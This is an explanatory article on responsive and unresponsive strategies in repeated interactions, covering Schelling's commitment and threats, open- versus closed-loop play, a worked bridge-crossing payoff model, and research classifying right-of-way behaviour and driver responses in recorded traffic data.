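# Responsive and unresponsive strategies in repeated interactions

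## What it means for a strategy to respond

Two drivers, Ana and Ben, reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends at about the same time, so one of them has to let the other cross first. Ana slows down and watches. She will stop if Ben keeps coming and cross if he stops. Ben drives on at a steady speed and would do so whether or not Ana stopped.

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, Ana and Ben have different kinds of strategy. Ana's is responsive and Ben's is unresponsive. The same difference appears in any interaction that lasts for several moves, such as those between firms that compete year after year, computers that share an internet link, a union and an employer, animals at a feeding site, or armies that trade attacks. The fields that study these cases use different words for it, so the definitions come first.

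### Histories and strategies

A history is the record of everything the players have done up to a given moment. "Both cars slowed, then Ben entered the bridge" is one history, and "both cars slowed, then both stopped" is another. A strategy is a rule for what a player does after every possible history, including those that never occur, so it covers more than a strategy in the everyday sense. For example, Ana's strategy includes what she would do if Ben stopped, even on a day when he doesn't.

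A strategy is responsive if the player acts differently after at least two histories that differ only in what others did. It is unresponsive if the player's actions are the same whatever the others do. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, listed the strategies open to a player who moves second when each side has two actions. There are four. If Ben moves first at the bridge and Ana sees what he does, hers are these:

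| Ana's strategy | If Ben goes | If Ben waits | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | Go | Go | Unresponsive |
| Always wait | Wait | Wait | Unresponsive |
| Do the opposite | Wait | Go | Responsive |
| Copy | Go | Wait | Responsive |

Copying the other driver at a narrow bridge leads to a crash or a standoff, but it is just as responsive as giving way. Copying does well in some other games, and the strategy called tit for tat consists of little else. An unresponsive player can also vary what they do. A bus driver who keeps to a timetable stops and starts all day, and a driver who tosses a coin at every bridge is unpredictable, but neither is responding to anyone.

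The number of possible strategies grows quickly as an interaction gets longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. *Reputation and Repeated Games* puts the number of strategies for one player over five rounds at more than two billion. A strategy must specify an action for every possible record of the other player's past choices. There is one possible record before round one (an empty one), two before round two, then four, eight and sixteen, for a total of 31. With two possible actions for each record, there are 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648, strategies. The player's own past actions don't add to the count because the strategy already determines them. Only 32 of these strategies are unresponsive, one for each fixed list of five actions.

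Responding to what others do is also different from thinking about what they want. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) call a way of playing "other responsive" if it ever changes when only the other players' payoffs change. They define the term for games in which everyone acts once, to pick out players who take account of other people's incentives. A lorry driver who never slows down because she reasons that no car will risk hitting a lorry is taking account of other people's incentives, but her strategy is still unresponsive in the sense used here.

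### Open-loop and closed-loop play

Engineers and economists who study dynamic games describe this distinction as one between open-loop and feedback play. In a dynamic game, the players' actions change a state over time, such as the positions and speeds of the cars near the bridge. In open-loop play, as S K, Gupta and colleagues define it in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026), each player sees the state only at the start and chooses every later action on that basis, so the action at time t is a function of the starting state, x₁. In feedback play, a form of closed-loop play, each player sees the current state before each action, so the action at time t is a function of the state at that time, xₜ.

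Open-loop strategies are unresponsive because nothing another player does after the start can affect them. Feedback strategies are usually responsive, but the player reacts to the state, not to whoever changed it. For example, a driver using a feedback strategy does the same thing whether a gust of wind or a rival's steering led to the cars' current positions and speeds.

The distinction matters even when everyone behaves as expected. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing her own while the others keep theirs. To check for one, each player considers what would happen if she departed from her plan. In the open-loop version, as *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic $N$-player differential games* (2026) sets out, the other players keep to their original actions and do not recalculate them along the new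 path. In the closed-loop version, the others keep their rules, but their actions may change because the state has changed, so a player considering a departure has to account for their reactions.

Whether strategies respond to the current state can change what players do in equilibrium. *Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) solves a game in which players consume at the expense of the environment. It solves the game once with closed-loop strategies, which respond to the state of the environment, and once with open-loop strategies, which do not. In both solutions, players with more awareness of local preservation consume less. A parameter for how a player perceives the global environment affects only the closed-loop solution. According to the paper, open-loop players behave more short-sightedly because they do not react to changes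 in the environment.

When there are many small players, one might expect open-loop and closed-loop equilibria to be nearly the same, because no single player changes much that others would want to react to. One driver in a large city, for example, has little effect on any other driver. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, investigate when this expectation is correct. The reasoning does not apply to a bridge with only two cars on it, because each driver is half of the traffic.

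Real encounters often fall between the two pure cases. S K and colleagues point out that at any moment two players may both observe each other, neither may, or only one may observe the other. The last case is common on roads, such as when a driver sees a pedestrian who has her back to the car.

### Responding and committing

Whether a player responds is a separate question from whether the player is committed, and all four combinations occur. Commitment means giving up the ability to revise a plan later, and the plan can be a fixed action or a rule for responding. Ben, who will not slow down for anyone, is unresponsive but not necessarily committed.

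| | Committed | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Unresponsive** | A driver who has thrown away the steering wheel | A pedestrian who has not noticed the car |
| **Responsive** | A player who has made a binding threat to retaliate | A player who looks at the other's last move and chooses afresh each round |

The steering wheel comes from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly removes the wheel can no longer swerve, which leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. According to *Strategic moves and commitment*, this works only if the commitment is irreversible and the other side can observe it. A driver who removes the wheel unseen gains nothing and is in much more danger. Schelling gives a more everyday example, a driver who approaches too fast to stop in time.

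A pedestrian who crosses the road without looking up is unresponsive only because she lacks information. She has not committed herself to crossing, and she would jump back at once if she saw the approaching car. The driver has to brake for her, just as he would have to swerve for an oncoming driver with no steering wheel. The difference is that he can get the pedestrian to move by sounding his horn, which would not work on a driver who cannot steer.

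Some people stay uninformed on purpose. Schelling describes a motorist at a busy intersection who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. The policeman has to ticket a motorist who sees the signal and ignores it, because that is insubordination, but he is too busy to ticket one who never saw it and may merely be stupid. Schelling adds that children are skilled at avoiding a parent's warning glance.

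A binding threat combines commitment with response. Schelling imagines one man with a gun and six bullets holding up twenty others. They could overwhelm him if they were willing to lose six men. But if he can announce a rule that whoever moves first gets shot first, he can deter them all, unless they find a way to move together. His strategy is responsive because his action depends entirely on theirs, and it works only if they believe he will stick to it.

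That belief is hard to create, because a player who makes a threat, in Schelling's sense, declares that she will do something she would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. A player who chooses afresh each round has the opposite problem. Because she keeps all her options, everyone can predict that she will choose her best reply, the action that gives her the highest payoff given what the others have done, and they can take advantage of it.

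Schelling calls an action a strategic move if it influences the other person's choice in the mover's favour by changing what that person expects the mover to do. A strategic move can be unconditional, which means it fixes an action, or it can be a response rule, which links a player's next action to what the other has just done. Threats and promises are response rules. Schelling often reserves the word "commitment" for unconditional moves and contrasts it with the threat, which fixes "a course of reaction". But he also describes the threat as a commitment to a strategy for moving second, and "commitment" has that wider sense here.

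One of his examples shows why a player would want to give up the ability to respond. Column chooses I or II, and Row sees the choice before picking i or ii.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays i** | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
| **Row plays ii** | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

If Row is free to respond, she will answer I with i and II with ii. Column anticipates this and plays I, which brings him 5, whereas II would bring him only 2. Row gets 2. Now suppose that before Column chooses, Row arranges a penalty of 5 on herself for playing i. Her payoffs in the top row fall to −3 and −4, so she will play ii whatever Column does. Column now gets 1 from I and 2 from II, so he plays II. Row gets 5 without incurring the penalty, a gain of 3, even though the penalty only lowered her own payoffs.

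Response rules can work in the same way. In another of Schelling's games, the first mover would choose I and earn 2, given the second player's best reply. But the second player can bind herself beforehand to answer I with an action that gives both players nothing, and to answer II in a way that gives the first mover 1. The first mover then prefers II. The second player has to bind herself because, if the threat fails, carrying it out lowers her payoff by 1. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts the ways of making such a rule believable into three groups: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Slantchev and Schelling both reject the common idea that a threat is credible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In Schelling's account, credibility depends on whether the target believes that the threatener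 cannot avoid carrying out the threat.

Commitment is dangerous because two people may commit themselves at once. Schelling considers two bargainers who negotiate by letter, each able to make a final offer that is binding once signed. If their letters cross in the post, both are bound to incompatible offers and there is no sale. Similarly, if two drivers heading toward each other both throw out their steering wheels, neither can swerve.

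### The bridge in numbers

The benefit of responding depends on whom one is likely to meet. Suppose many drivers use the bridge, they meet in random pairs, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of driver is coming. If both go, they crash and each gets −10. If only one goes, that driver gets 2 and the one who waits gets 0. If both wait, each gets −1 for the lost time.

Unresponsive drivers always go, while responsive drivers wait for the other car to pass before they cross. When two responsive drivers meet, each waits for the other and neither moves, which is called deadlock.

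Let p be the share of unresponsive drivers. A driver who always goes meets another of the same kind with probability p and a responsive driver with probability 1 − p, so going earns on average

−10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p.

A responsive driver gets 0 against an unresponsive one and −1 against another responsive one, so responding earns

0 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = −(1 − p).

The two do equally well when 2 − 12p = −(1 − p), which gives 13p = 3 and p = 3/13, or about 23 percent.

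| Share of unresponsive drivers | Going earns | Responding earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| 3/13 (about 23%) | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 50% | −4 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −10 | 0 |

Each kind does best when it is rare. A driver who never yields always gets to go first when everyone else yields, and when nobody else yields, a driver who does avoids the crashes the others have. If drivers tend to copy whichever kind is doing better, the share will move towards 3/13 from either side and stay there.

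At that share, both kinds of driver lose on average. Out of every 169 meetings, an average of 9 are crashes, 60 go smoothly and 100 are deadlocks, in which two polite drivers wait for each other.

The unresponsive share at the balance depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from a crash is −c instead of −10, the share is 3/(c + 3), which is about 3 percent when c is 100. The share also depends on what happens when two responsive drivers meet. If they had a fair way to settle at once which of them goes, each would get 2 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1 instead of −1. With c at 10, the balance would then move to 1/11, and both kinds of driver would do better. A large part of the unresponsive drivers' advantage in this example therefore comes from the responsive drivers' difficulty in settling who goes.

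Biologists have found a related pattern in models of animal behaviour. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, a review, describes a model in which responsive individuals give up some payoff to sample their surroundings and can then switch to the better patch, while unresponsive ones avoid that loss and do what is good on average. As more individuals switch to the better patch, competition there reduces the benefit of responding. These animals respond to the environment and not directly to one another, so the mechanism differs from the one at the bridge, but in both cases responding becomes less worthwhile as more individuals do it.

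### What an observer can see

All of this assumes we know which drivers are which. That is hard to tell in practice, because a strategy specifies what a player would do after every possible course of play, and an observer sees only one.

A single run of a five-round prisoner's dilemma shows only a small part of a player's strategy. The strategy specifies a move for each of 31 situations, and the run passes through five of them. The moves in the other 26 remain unknown, so 2²⁶ strategies, about 67 million, fit the run equally well. Exactly one of those is unresponsive. If both players defected in all five rounds, for example, either of them may be a player who always defects or one who would have cooperated once the other did.

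Suppose Ben has crossed the bridge a hundred times without slowing down, and every driver he met stopped for him. We can't tell from this record whether he is unresponsive or would have braked for anyone who kept coming, because nobody did. A responsive player looks unresponsive until someone tests him. Some players have good reason to keep up that appearance, since a reputation for never yielding is useful even to people who would yield.

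It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and call a player responsive when she changed course for some other reason. Ana may seem to slow down in response to Ben's approach, but she may have seen a pothole. Two drivers may slow down together because it has started to rain. Some fields also use the word more broadly, which adds to the confusion. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* uses it for adjustment to any outside stimulus, which would include the pothole and the rain as well as Ben. Here, only responses to other players' actions count.

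Commitment is even harder to observe, because a driver who cannot swerve leaves the same tracks as one who can but never does. Schelling warned that an observer can rarely tell with confidence whether someone is using a tactic by calculation, intuition or accident.

The direct way to find out whether a strategy responds is to change what one player does, keep everything else the same, and watch the other player. An experimenter can do this by sending a car to the bridge and tossing a coin each day to decide whether it stops or keeps coming. A researcher who has only recordings has to search them for meetings that differed only in what the other driver did, and there may not be any.

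## Right of way at an intersection

Most meetings on the road are easier than the one at the bridge, because a traffic rule gives one party right of way, the priority to pass the point where their paths cross. If both follow the rule, the one with right of way goes first and the other waits.

People don't always follow the rule. A pedestrian may wave a car through, and a driver may turn across a crosswalk that someone has already stepped onto. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) classifies what road users do in such cases. Its purpose is to provide a common vocabulary for the strategies that driverless cars' planning software produces, but the categories fit human road users equally well. It covers places where the crossing point is fixed, such as intersections and roundabouts, but not lane changes.

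### First moves and later responses

The classification depends on a road user's first move, given who has right of way, and on whether they later change their movement in response to the other party. When everyone follows the rule, the first move settles the encounter, but later responses matter if someone breaks the rule or misreads the situation.

Suppose a pedestrian has right of way at a crosswalk and a driver wants to turn across it. If she starts to walk, Sarkar and colleagues call her strategy adherence. Her adherence is unresponsive if she keeps a steady pace even when the car turns towards her. She may not have seen the car, or she may have seen it and expect the driver to stop once he notices that she won't. Her adherence is responsive if she reacts to the car by slowing down, hurrying to clear the way or stopping to let it pass. These reactions affect the driver very differently,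 but they all show him that she has seen the car.

A pedestrian who stands at the kerb and lets the driver go first is using a strategy of relinquishment. If the driver also waits, an unresponsive pedestrian keeps waiting, while a responsive one starts to walk when she sees that the car isn't moving. Some countries, including Austria, require road users to signal when they give up their right of way.

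The driver commits a violation if he starts to turn when the pedestrian has right of way. The violation is unresponsive if he continues whatever she does, and responsive if he changes his movement when she insists on her right. He usually does this by braking, but speeding up also counts. One example is a driver who turns left in front of a car that has priority, sees that it isn't going to yield, and accelerates to avoid getting stuck in the middle of the intersection.

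Either party can also start forcefully to deter the other. Sarkar and colleagues call this assertive adherence when the road user has right of way and aggressive violation when they don't. Both are marked by unusually high acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A pedestrian who strides out fast to stop a driver from cutting in is assertive, and a driver who accelerates hard into the turn in front of a pedestrian is aggressive. Both can still be responsive, because a forceful start doesn't commit them to continuing. The driver can brake a second later, unlike a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel and can no longer change course.

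The last category is taking another path. For example, if the pedestrian and the car have both stopped, she may walk behind the car. Either party can take another path, as a first move or as a later response.

Adherence means following the rule, so a pedestrian with right of way adheres by crossing, and a driver without it adheres by waiting. A driver who waits at first and then turns because the pedestrian stays at the kerb is also adhering, but responsively.

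### Which pairings end in a collision or a deadlock

Sarkar and colleagues discuss several pairings of strategies and leave a full account of the outcomes to later work. The table below fills in the remaining outcomes based on their definitions, assuming that road users give way by stopping and that neither party takes another path.

| | Driver waits whatever she does | Driver waits, but goes if she stays put | Driver goes, but stops if she keeps coming | Driver goes whatever she does |
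|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes whatever he does** | She crosses | She crosses | He stops and she crosses | Collision |
| **Pedestrian goes, but stops if he keeps coming** | She crosses | She crosses | Deadlock if both stop | She stops and he turns |
| **Pedestrian waits, but goes if he stays put** | She crosses after a delay | Brief deadlock, then one or both move | He turns | He turns |
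| **Pedestrian waits whatever he does** | Lasting deadlock | He turns after a delay | He turns | He turns |

A pedestrian who never yields crosses first unless the driver never yields either. This gives people a reason to walk out in front of any car they expect to stop, which is a problem for makers of cautious driverless cars.

The collision requires two unresponsive parties, but neither has to be reckless. Often they can't see each other. Sarkar (2022), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes a study with Maximilian Kahn that added view-blocking vehicles to recorded scenes from a busy Canadian intersection. The simulation produced 105,914 scenes in which one vehicle hid another, and 80 of them ended in a crash that an emergency manoeuvre could not prevent. In 69 of the 80, a driver had followed another vehicle into a turn without noticing the oncoming traffic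 behind it. On average, the drivers in the 80 crashes could first see each other 1.65 seconds before impact, so even a responsive driver had little time to respond.

At the bridge, two responsive drivers deadlocked because each waited for the other. The table shows that two unresponsive parties can also deadlock. A pedestrian and a driver who both wait whatever happens will wait forever, but the deadlock is temporary if at least one of them responds to the other's waiting. Sarkar and colleagues list the ways out: the party with right of way goes, the other party goes, or one of them takes another path. Both may also start at the same moment, which can return them to deadlock.

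### Deadlock when nobody has priority

Sometimes traffic rules produce a deadlock. At a German T-intersection without signs, drivers must give way to traffic from the right, and a driver turning left must give way to oncoming traffic. Suppose three cars arrive at once, one from each arm. The driver from the left must give way to the car coming up the stem of the T, whose driver must give way to the car from the right. If the car from the right is turning left into the stem, its driver must let the car from the left pass first. Each driver then has to wait for another, so no one may go.

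*Drive first or yield?* (Strelau and Deml, 2025) reports that about 9 percent of vehicle interactions in a five-hour observation of one T-intersection were deadlocks of this sort. German law tells the drivers to cooperate but doesn't specify who should go first. *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations* (Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues) classifies drivers' observed behaviour at T-intersections and narrow passages as offensive or defensive. In the experiments that Strelau and Deml summarise, drivers tend to go first when the other driver brakes or flashes their headlights, and tend to stop when the other driver keeps their speed. This is the strategy of doing the opposite, which settles who goes first unless the drivers all slow down at the same moment.

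Drivers also differ in how much they want to go first. They prefer to go first at narrow passages, which are simpler. Imbsweiler, Ruesch and colleagues (2018) found in *Cooperation behaviour of road users in t-intersections during deadlock situations* that drivers at T-intersections prefer to let others go first. If too many drivers had this preference, the deadlock would last longer.

Strelau and Deml tested whether making a T-intersection look more complicated would make drivers more hesitant. In three online studies, they showed 98 people videos of an approach to a deadlock and asked what they would do. Extra buildings and street objects, more traffic and more pedestrians made almost no difference. But people coming up the stem of the T were more likely to yield than people coming from the left or right. What people expected of the other cars also varied with the priority rule as seen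 from their own position. Strelau and Deml take this as a sign that many drivers do not recognise a deadlock. People may act differently, though, when they are driving and a real car is waiting.

### Matching sequences to categories

Sarkar and colleagues classify strategies automatically by reducing each decision to one of two manoeuvres, wait (w) or proceed (p), and comparing the resulting sequence with a set of patterns. The patterns are regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text. In this notation, w⁺ means one or more waits in a row, and {w|p}* means any sequence of waits and proceeds, including an empty one.

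| Pattern | Meaning | With right of way | Without right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| w⁺ | Always wait | Unresponsive relinquishment | Unresponsive adherence |
| p⁺ | Always proceed | Unresponsive adherence | Unresponsive violation |
| w⁺p{w\|p}* | Wait first, proceed at least once later | Responsive relinquishment | Responsive adherence |
| p⁺w{w\|p}* | Proceed first, wait at least once later | Responsive adherence | Responsive violation |

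Suppose a pedestrian with right of way steps onto the crosswalk, stops when the car comes closer, and then walks on. Her sequence is proceed, wait, proceed (p, w, p). The initial p rules out the first and third patterns, and the w in the middle rules out the second. The sequence fits the fourth pattern, which has a p, then a w, then another p. Because she has right of way, this is responsive adherence. The same sequence from the driver would be a responsive violation.

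Suppose the driver holds back for two decisions and turns at the third, which gives w, w, p. This fits the third pattern, and because he doesn't have right of way, it counts as responsive adherence. If the pedestrian had produced the same sequence, it would be responsive relinquishment. Assertive and aggressive strategies have their own patterns, which start with a forceful proceed (pₐ) instead of an ordinary one.

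### The simulated crossings

Sarkar and colleagues used these patterns to compare two theories of how people choose strategies. They simulated 1,250 games between a pedestrian and a vehicle and 2,500 between two vehicles, on a map of an intersection in New York City. In the pedestrian games, a pedestrian with right of way has just started to cross, and a car turning right should wait for her. In the vehicle games, a car turning right has priority over a car turning left. The games differ in their starting speeds, which range from 1.3 to 1.8 metres per second for pedestrians and from 1 to 12 for vehicles. Each game lasts 4 seconds and has three decisions, one every 1.3 seconds.

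Players care about safety and progress. The safety score runs from −1 to 1 and rises with the smallest distance between the two players. The progress score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the distance a player covers. Breaking the right-of-way rule lowers a player's safety score by 0.25.

A player's risk tolerance, γ, can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The player values an action by its safety score if that score is −γ or lower, and otherwise by its progress score. Suppose, ignoring later decisions, that walking on would give a pedestrian a safety score of −0.2 and a progress score of 0.8, while stopping would give her 0.9 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, both safety scores are above the threshold of −0.5, so she compares the progress scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and walks on. If γ is −0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Walking on is then worth its safety score, −0.2, and stopping is worth its progress score, 0.1, so she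 stops.

The first theory is quantal level-k. Level-k reasoning sorts players by how many steps they take in thinking about each other. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the other's aims. A level-1 player assumes the other is level-0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player assumes the other is level-1 and does the same, and so on. For example, if level-0 drivers always go, a level-1 pedestrian waits, and a level-2 driver expects her to wait and goes.

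"Quantal" means that players make mistakes, and that mistakes are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. In the usual formula, the probability of an action with payoff u is proportional to e^(λu), where λ measures how precisely players choose. Sarkar and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes choices rather imprecise for payoffs on this scale. A player choosing between actions worth 0.8 and 0.1 would pick the better one only about two-thirds of the time. All the players in the simulation are level-1, and they imagine a level-0 opponent who optimistically picks the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely. Each player is therefore wrong about the other, who is also level-1.

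The second theory is subgame perfect epsilon-Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to be a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never reach. This rules out bluffs, such as a pedestrian planning to walk into the path of a moving car when she would rather stop once the moment comes. Epsilon is a margin for error, here 0.1, so a pair of strategies still counts as an equilibrium if neither player could gain more than that by changing strategy. Under both theories, the players know each other's risk tolerance, which strangers at a crosswalk usually don't.

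### When ignoring the other party pays

Under both theories, players with right of way used unresponsive strategies more often than responsive ones. Some kept going, while others kept waiting. The simulation didn't model inattention, so none of them was distracted. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that an unresponsive strategy can be the best choice even for someone who sees the other party clearly. An observer therefore can't infer from a pedestrian's steady pace that she hasn't noticed the car.

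The theories differed in how often both players followed the traffic rule. Under quantal level-k, the most common result in the pedestrian games was unresponsive adherence on both sides, in which the pedestrian crosses and the driver waits. This happened in about 30 percent of games, compared with fewer than 10 percent under the equilibrium theory. In the games between vehicles, the driver with the right of way more often started to go and then stopped for a driver who was violating it under the equilibrium theory than under quantal level-k. Under both theories, the pedestrian and the driver frequently waited for each other throughout the game. However, each game lasts only 4 seconds, and some of these players might have moved if it had lasted a second longer.

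The more risk a pedestrian tolerated, the more likely she was to cross without responding and the less likely to wait without responding. Responsive adherence, however, peaked at a risk tolerance of −0.5, which Sarkar and colleagues describe as medium although it is below the middle of the scale. The most cautious players never claimed their right of way, so they could not start and then give way, while the boldest claimed it and didn't give way to anyone. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could infer from this pattern that a responsive road user is probably more cautious than an unresponsive one.

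### How well the theories fit real drivers

The simulation shows what two theories predict, but real drivers may fit neither. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021), the same three researchers tested several theories on 1,678 recorded encounters between a turning vehicle and an oncoming one at intersections in Canada and Germany. They counted how often each theory could reproduce what the driver did.

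| Theory | Left turns, Canada (1,103) | Right turns, Canada (311) | Left turns, Germany (187) | Right turns, Germany (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating driver | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Non-accommodating driver | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Optimist | 33% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 1 | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Level-1 driver facing the first two kinds | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |

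An accommodating driver waits whenever there is a safe enough way to wait, and goes otherwise. A non-accommodating driver goes whenever there is a safe enough way to go, and waits otherwise. Neither reasons about what the other driver wants, so both are level-0. Both are still responsive, because whether waiting or going is safe enough depends on where the other car is.

The optimist and quantal level-k, which Sarkar and colleagues had used in the simulated crossings, fit the recordings poorly. The comparison is a little unfair to quantal level-k, which counted as a match only if it gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least one half. The accommodating and non-accommodating drivers together account for every recorded turn, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers could choose whatever safety threshold suited each driver, and two opposite rules with adjustable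 thresholds can fit almost any behaviour.

In *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, Sarkar also compared thirty models of single decisions at a busy intersection. In the best model, each driver expects everyone else to obey the basic traffic rules and responds accordingly. If real drivers think this way, right of way works largely because people count on it, and a violation will surprise them.

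Sarkar also extends the classification to regulation. Carmakers may want to keep their planning software secret, while a regulator needs to know how the cars will behave. If a program translated the software's strategies into categories such as "unresponsive violation", the regulator could set rules for the categories without seeing the code.

### Does a change of manoeuvre show a response?

This method would often mislead a regulator about who is really responding, because it counts any switch between waiting and proceeding as a response, whatever caused it. With three decisions there are eight possible sequences, and only two of them, all waits and all proceeds, count as unresponsive. A pedestrian who tossed a coin at each decision would be classified as responsive three times out of four, although she would be ignoring the car. A driver who always waits for two decisions at a crosswalk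 and then proceeds, whether or not anyone is there, would also be classified as responsive.

The patterns also miss real responses. A pedestrian who hurries across because a car is coming is responsive by definition, but hurrying is still proceeding, so her sequence is p, p, p and the method classifies her as unresponsive. The forceful patterns similarly miss Sarkar and colleagues' own example of responsive assertive adherence, a driver who starts a turn aggressively and continues it normally once the other car gives way. No pattern matches a forceful proceed followed by an ordinary one. Sarkar and colleagues mention that a finer method could use acceleration as well as manoeuvres, which would help with both cases.

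Finer measurements would still cover only one course of play. If nobody tests a responsive player during it, that player looks unresponsive. Some of the strategies counted as unresponsive in the simulated crossings may belong to such players, so the finding that unresponsive strategies were more common is less certain than the finding that they can benefit the players who use them. Researchers can check this in a simulation by replaying a game with only the driver's action changed, because the computer has each player's complete strategy.

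When complete strategies aren't available, researchers can compare many encounters. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) maps how often pedestrians yield at different vehicle speeds and distances. For the pedestrians built into CARLA, a driving simulator, the probability of yielding stayed below 20 percent at every combination of speed and distance. This indicates that they don't respond to the vehicle at all, which a single crossing could not have shown.

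In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) found a measurable response to the vehicle that changed first in only about 41 percent of the recorded traffic cases they could assess, so the order of events alone does not reliably show that one vehicle responded to another.

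## Who reacts to whom in recorded traffic

Drones above junctions and sensors on test cars have recorded the paths of a very large number of vehicles. These recordings show who slowed down, when and by how much. It is much harder to tell whether one driver slowed down because of another, since nobody can rerun the same encounter with one driver acting differently.

### What counts as an interaction

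*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) gives a definition that other traffic researchers have adopted. Two road users interact if both behave differently than they otherwise would because they may be about to use the same piece of road at the same time. Observers have no access to drivers' intentions, so the definition requires only that an observer can reasonably interpret the behaviour this way.

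An encounter between two road users isn't an interaction if only one of them adapts. For example, a pedestrian might wait for a car to pass while the driver neither changes speed nor pays her any visible attention. It could still count as an interaction if the driver had noticed her and then kept his eyes on the road to show that he wouldn't yield.

People can interact in this sense without having responsive strategies. Suppose a driver stops at a junction whenever another car is near and stays there whatever that car does. The conflict changes her behaviour, but her strategy is unresponsive. Comparing how people behave when they meet and when they don't shows whether they interact, but testing whether a strategy is responsive requires comparing two meetings in which the other party acts differently.

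*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts the definition and points out that two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually don't interact, because each goes or waits in response to the lights rather than to the other driver.

### Timing the changes

Li and colleagues tried to measure from speed alone who changes first and whether the other responds. They searched recordings for pairs of vehicles in which one follows the other, one merges into the other's lane, or their paths cross. For merging and crossing, the two had to reach the shared space within a second of each other. At least one vehicle also had to depart from a steady speed by much more than it usually did when no other vehicle was involved. This rule keeps pairs in which only one driver adapts, which Markkula and colleagues would exclude, but drops pairs in which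 neither does, so the results can't show how often two drivers ignore each other.

For each vehicle, Li and colleagues calculate a reference speed, which is how fast it would have gone if it had followed its lane towards its destination, slowing only for things like bends and stop lines. A change begins when the difference between the actual speed and the reference rises above 0.3 metres per second (about 1 kilometre per hour) and stays above that for at least 400 milliseconds.

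Suppose Ben is joining a main road from a slip road, and Ana is coming up in the lane he wants. His reference speed is 13 metres per second and hers is 15. At 1.7 seconds into the recording, he starts to accelerate, gaining 1 metre per second every second. At 2.0 seconds he is 0.3 metres per second above his reference, so his change begins then. Ana starts to slow down at the same rate at 2.4 seconds. She is 0.3 below her reference at 2.7 seconds, so her change begins then.

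Ben's change came 0.7 seconds before Ana's. This gap is more than 0.4 seconds, so the event is sequential. It would have been concurrent if the gap had been 0.4 seconds or less, and one-sided if Ana had kept her speed.

Ana's speed may already have been varying before Ben's change, so she counts as responding only if she departs from her reference by more than she had before. The threshold is 0.3 or the mean of her earlier deviations plus two standard deviations, whichever is larger. If the mean was 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, the threshold is 0.4. Ana passes it at 2.8 seconds, so she responds with a lag of 0.8 seconds. If she hadn't passed it within two seconds of Ben's change, she would normally have counted as not responding. If she had already changed before he did, she would have been "preactive".

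The last step is to look at all the changes in the event. Ana and Ben make no more changes, so their order is stable. The order is alternating if it reverses at least twice, as it might if the two kept adjusting in turn. Li and colleagues match concurrent changes to games in which players move at the same time, sequential changes to games in which one player sees the other's move first, and a stable order to the leader-follower models that economists apply to competing firms.

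### Results from six datasets

Li and colleagues found 11,879 events in six collections of recordings.

| Dataset | Roads | Events | Response share |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | Highways, city roads and roundabouts | 765 | 40.0% |
| highD | German motorways | 1,387 | 47.6% |
| inD | German intersections | 225 | 42.8% |
| rounD | German roundabouts | 1,371 | 47.5% |
| Waymo | City and suburban streets | 5,565 | 27.1% |
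| nuPlan | City streets | 2,566 | 43.2% |

Between 34 and 59 percent of events were concurrent and between 34 and 55 percent were sequential, depending on the dataset and the type of encounter. One-sided events were rarer, reaching at most 13 percent, where paths crossed at German roundabouts. This may be because a driver already in the roundabout normally has right of way and can often keep going while the other waits.

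The order was stable in 80 to 100 percent of sequential events. The 100 percent figure comes from cars following each other in inD, which had only 12 such events, about half of them sequential. Most events were also very short, with median lengths of 2.2 to 3.5 seconds across the datasets, which leaves little time for the order to reverse twice. The high figures therefore give only modest support to leader-follower models. Li and colleagues conclude that different games suit different encounters. They add that timing doesn't establish what drivers knew, what they wanted or what strategies they used.

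### What the 41 percent means

The 41 percent mentioned earlier is the mean response share across the six datasets (41.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35.2 to 46.0). The share is the number of responses divided by the number of responses plus preactive cases. It excludes cases of no response, so it does not mean that when one driver changes speed, the other responds about two times in five.

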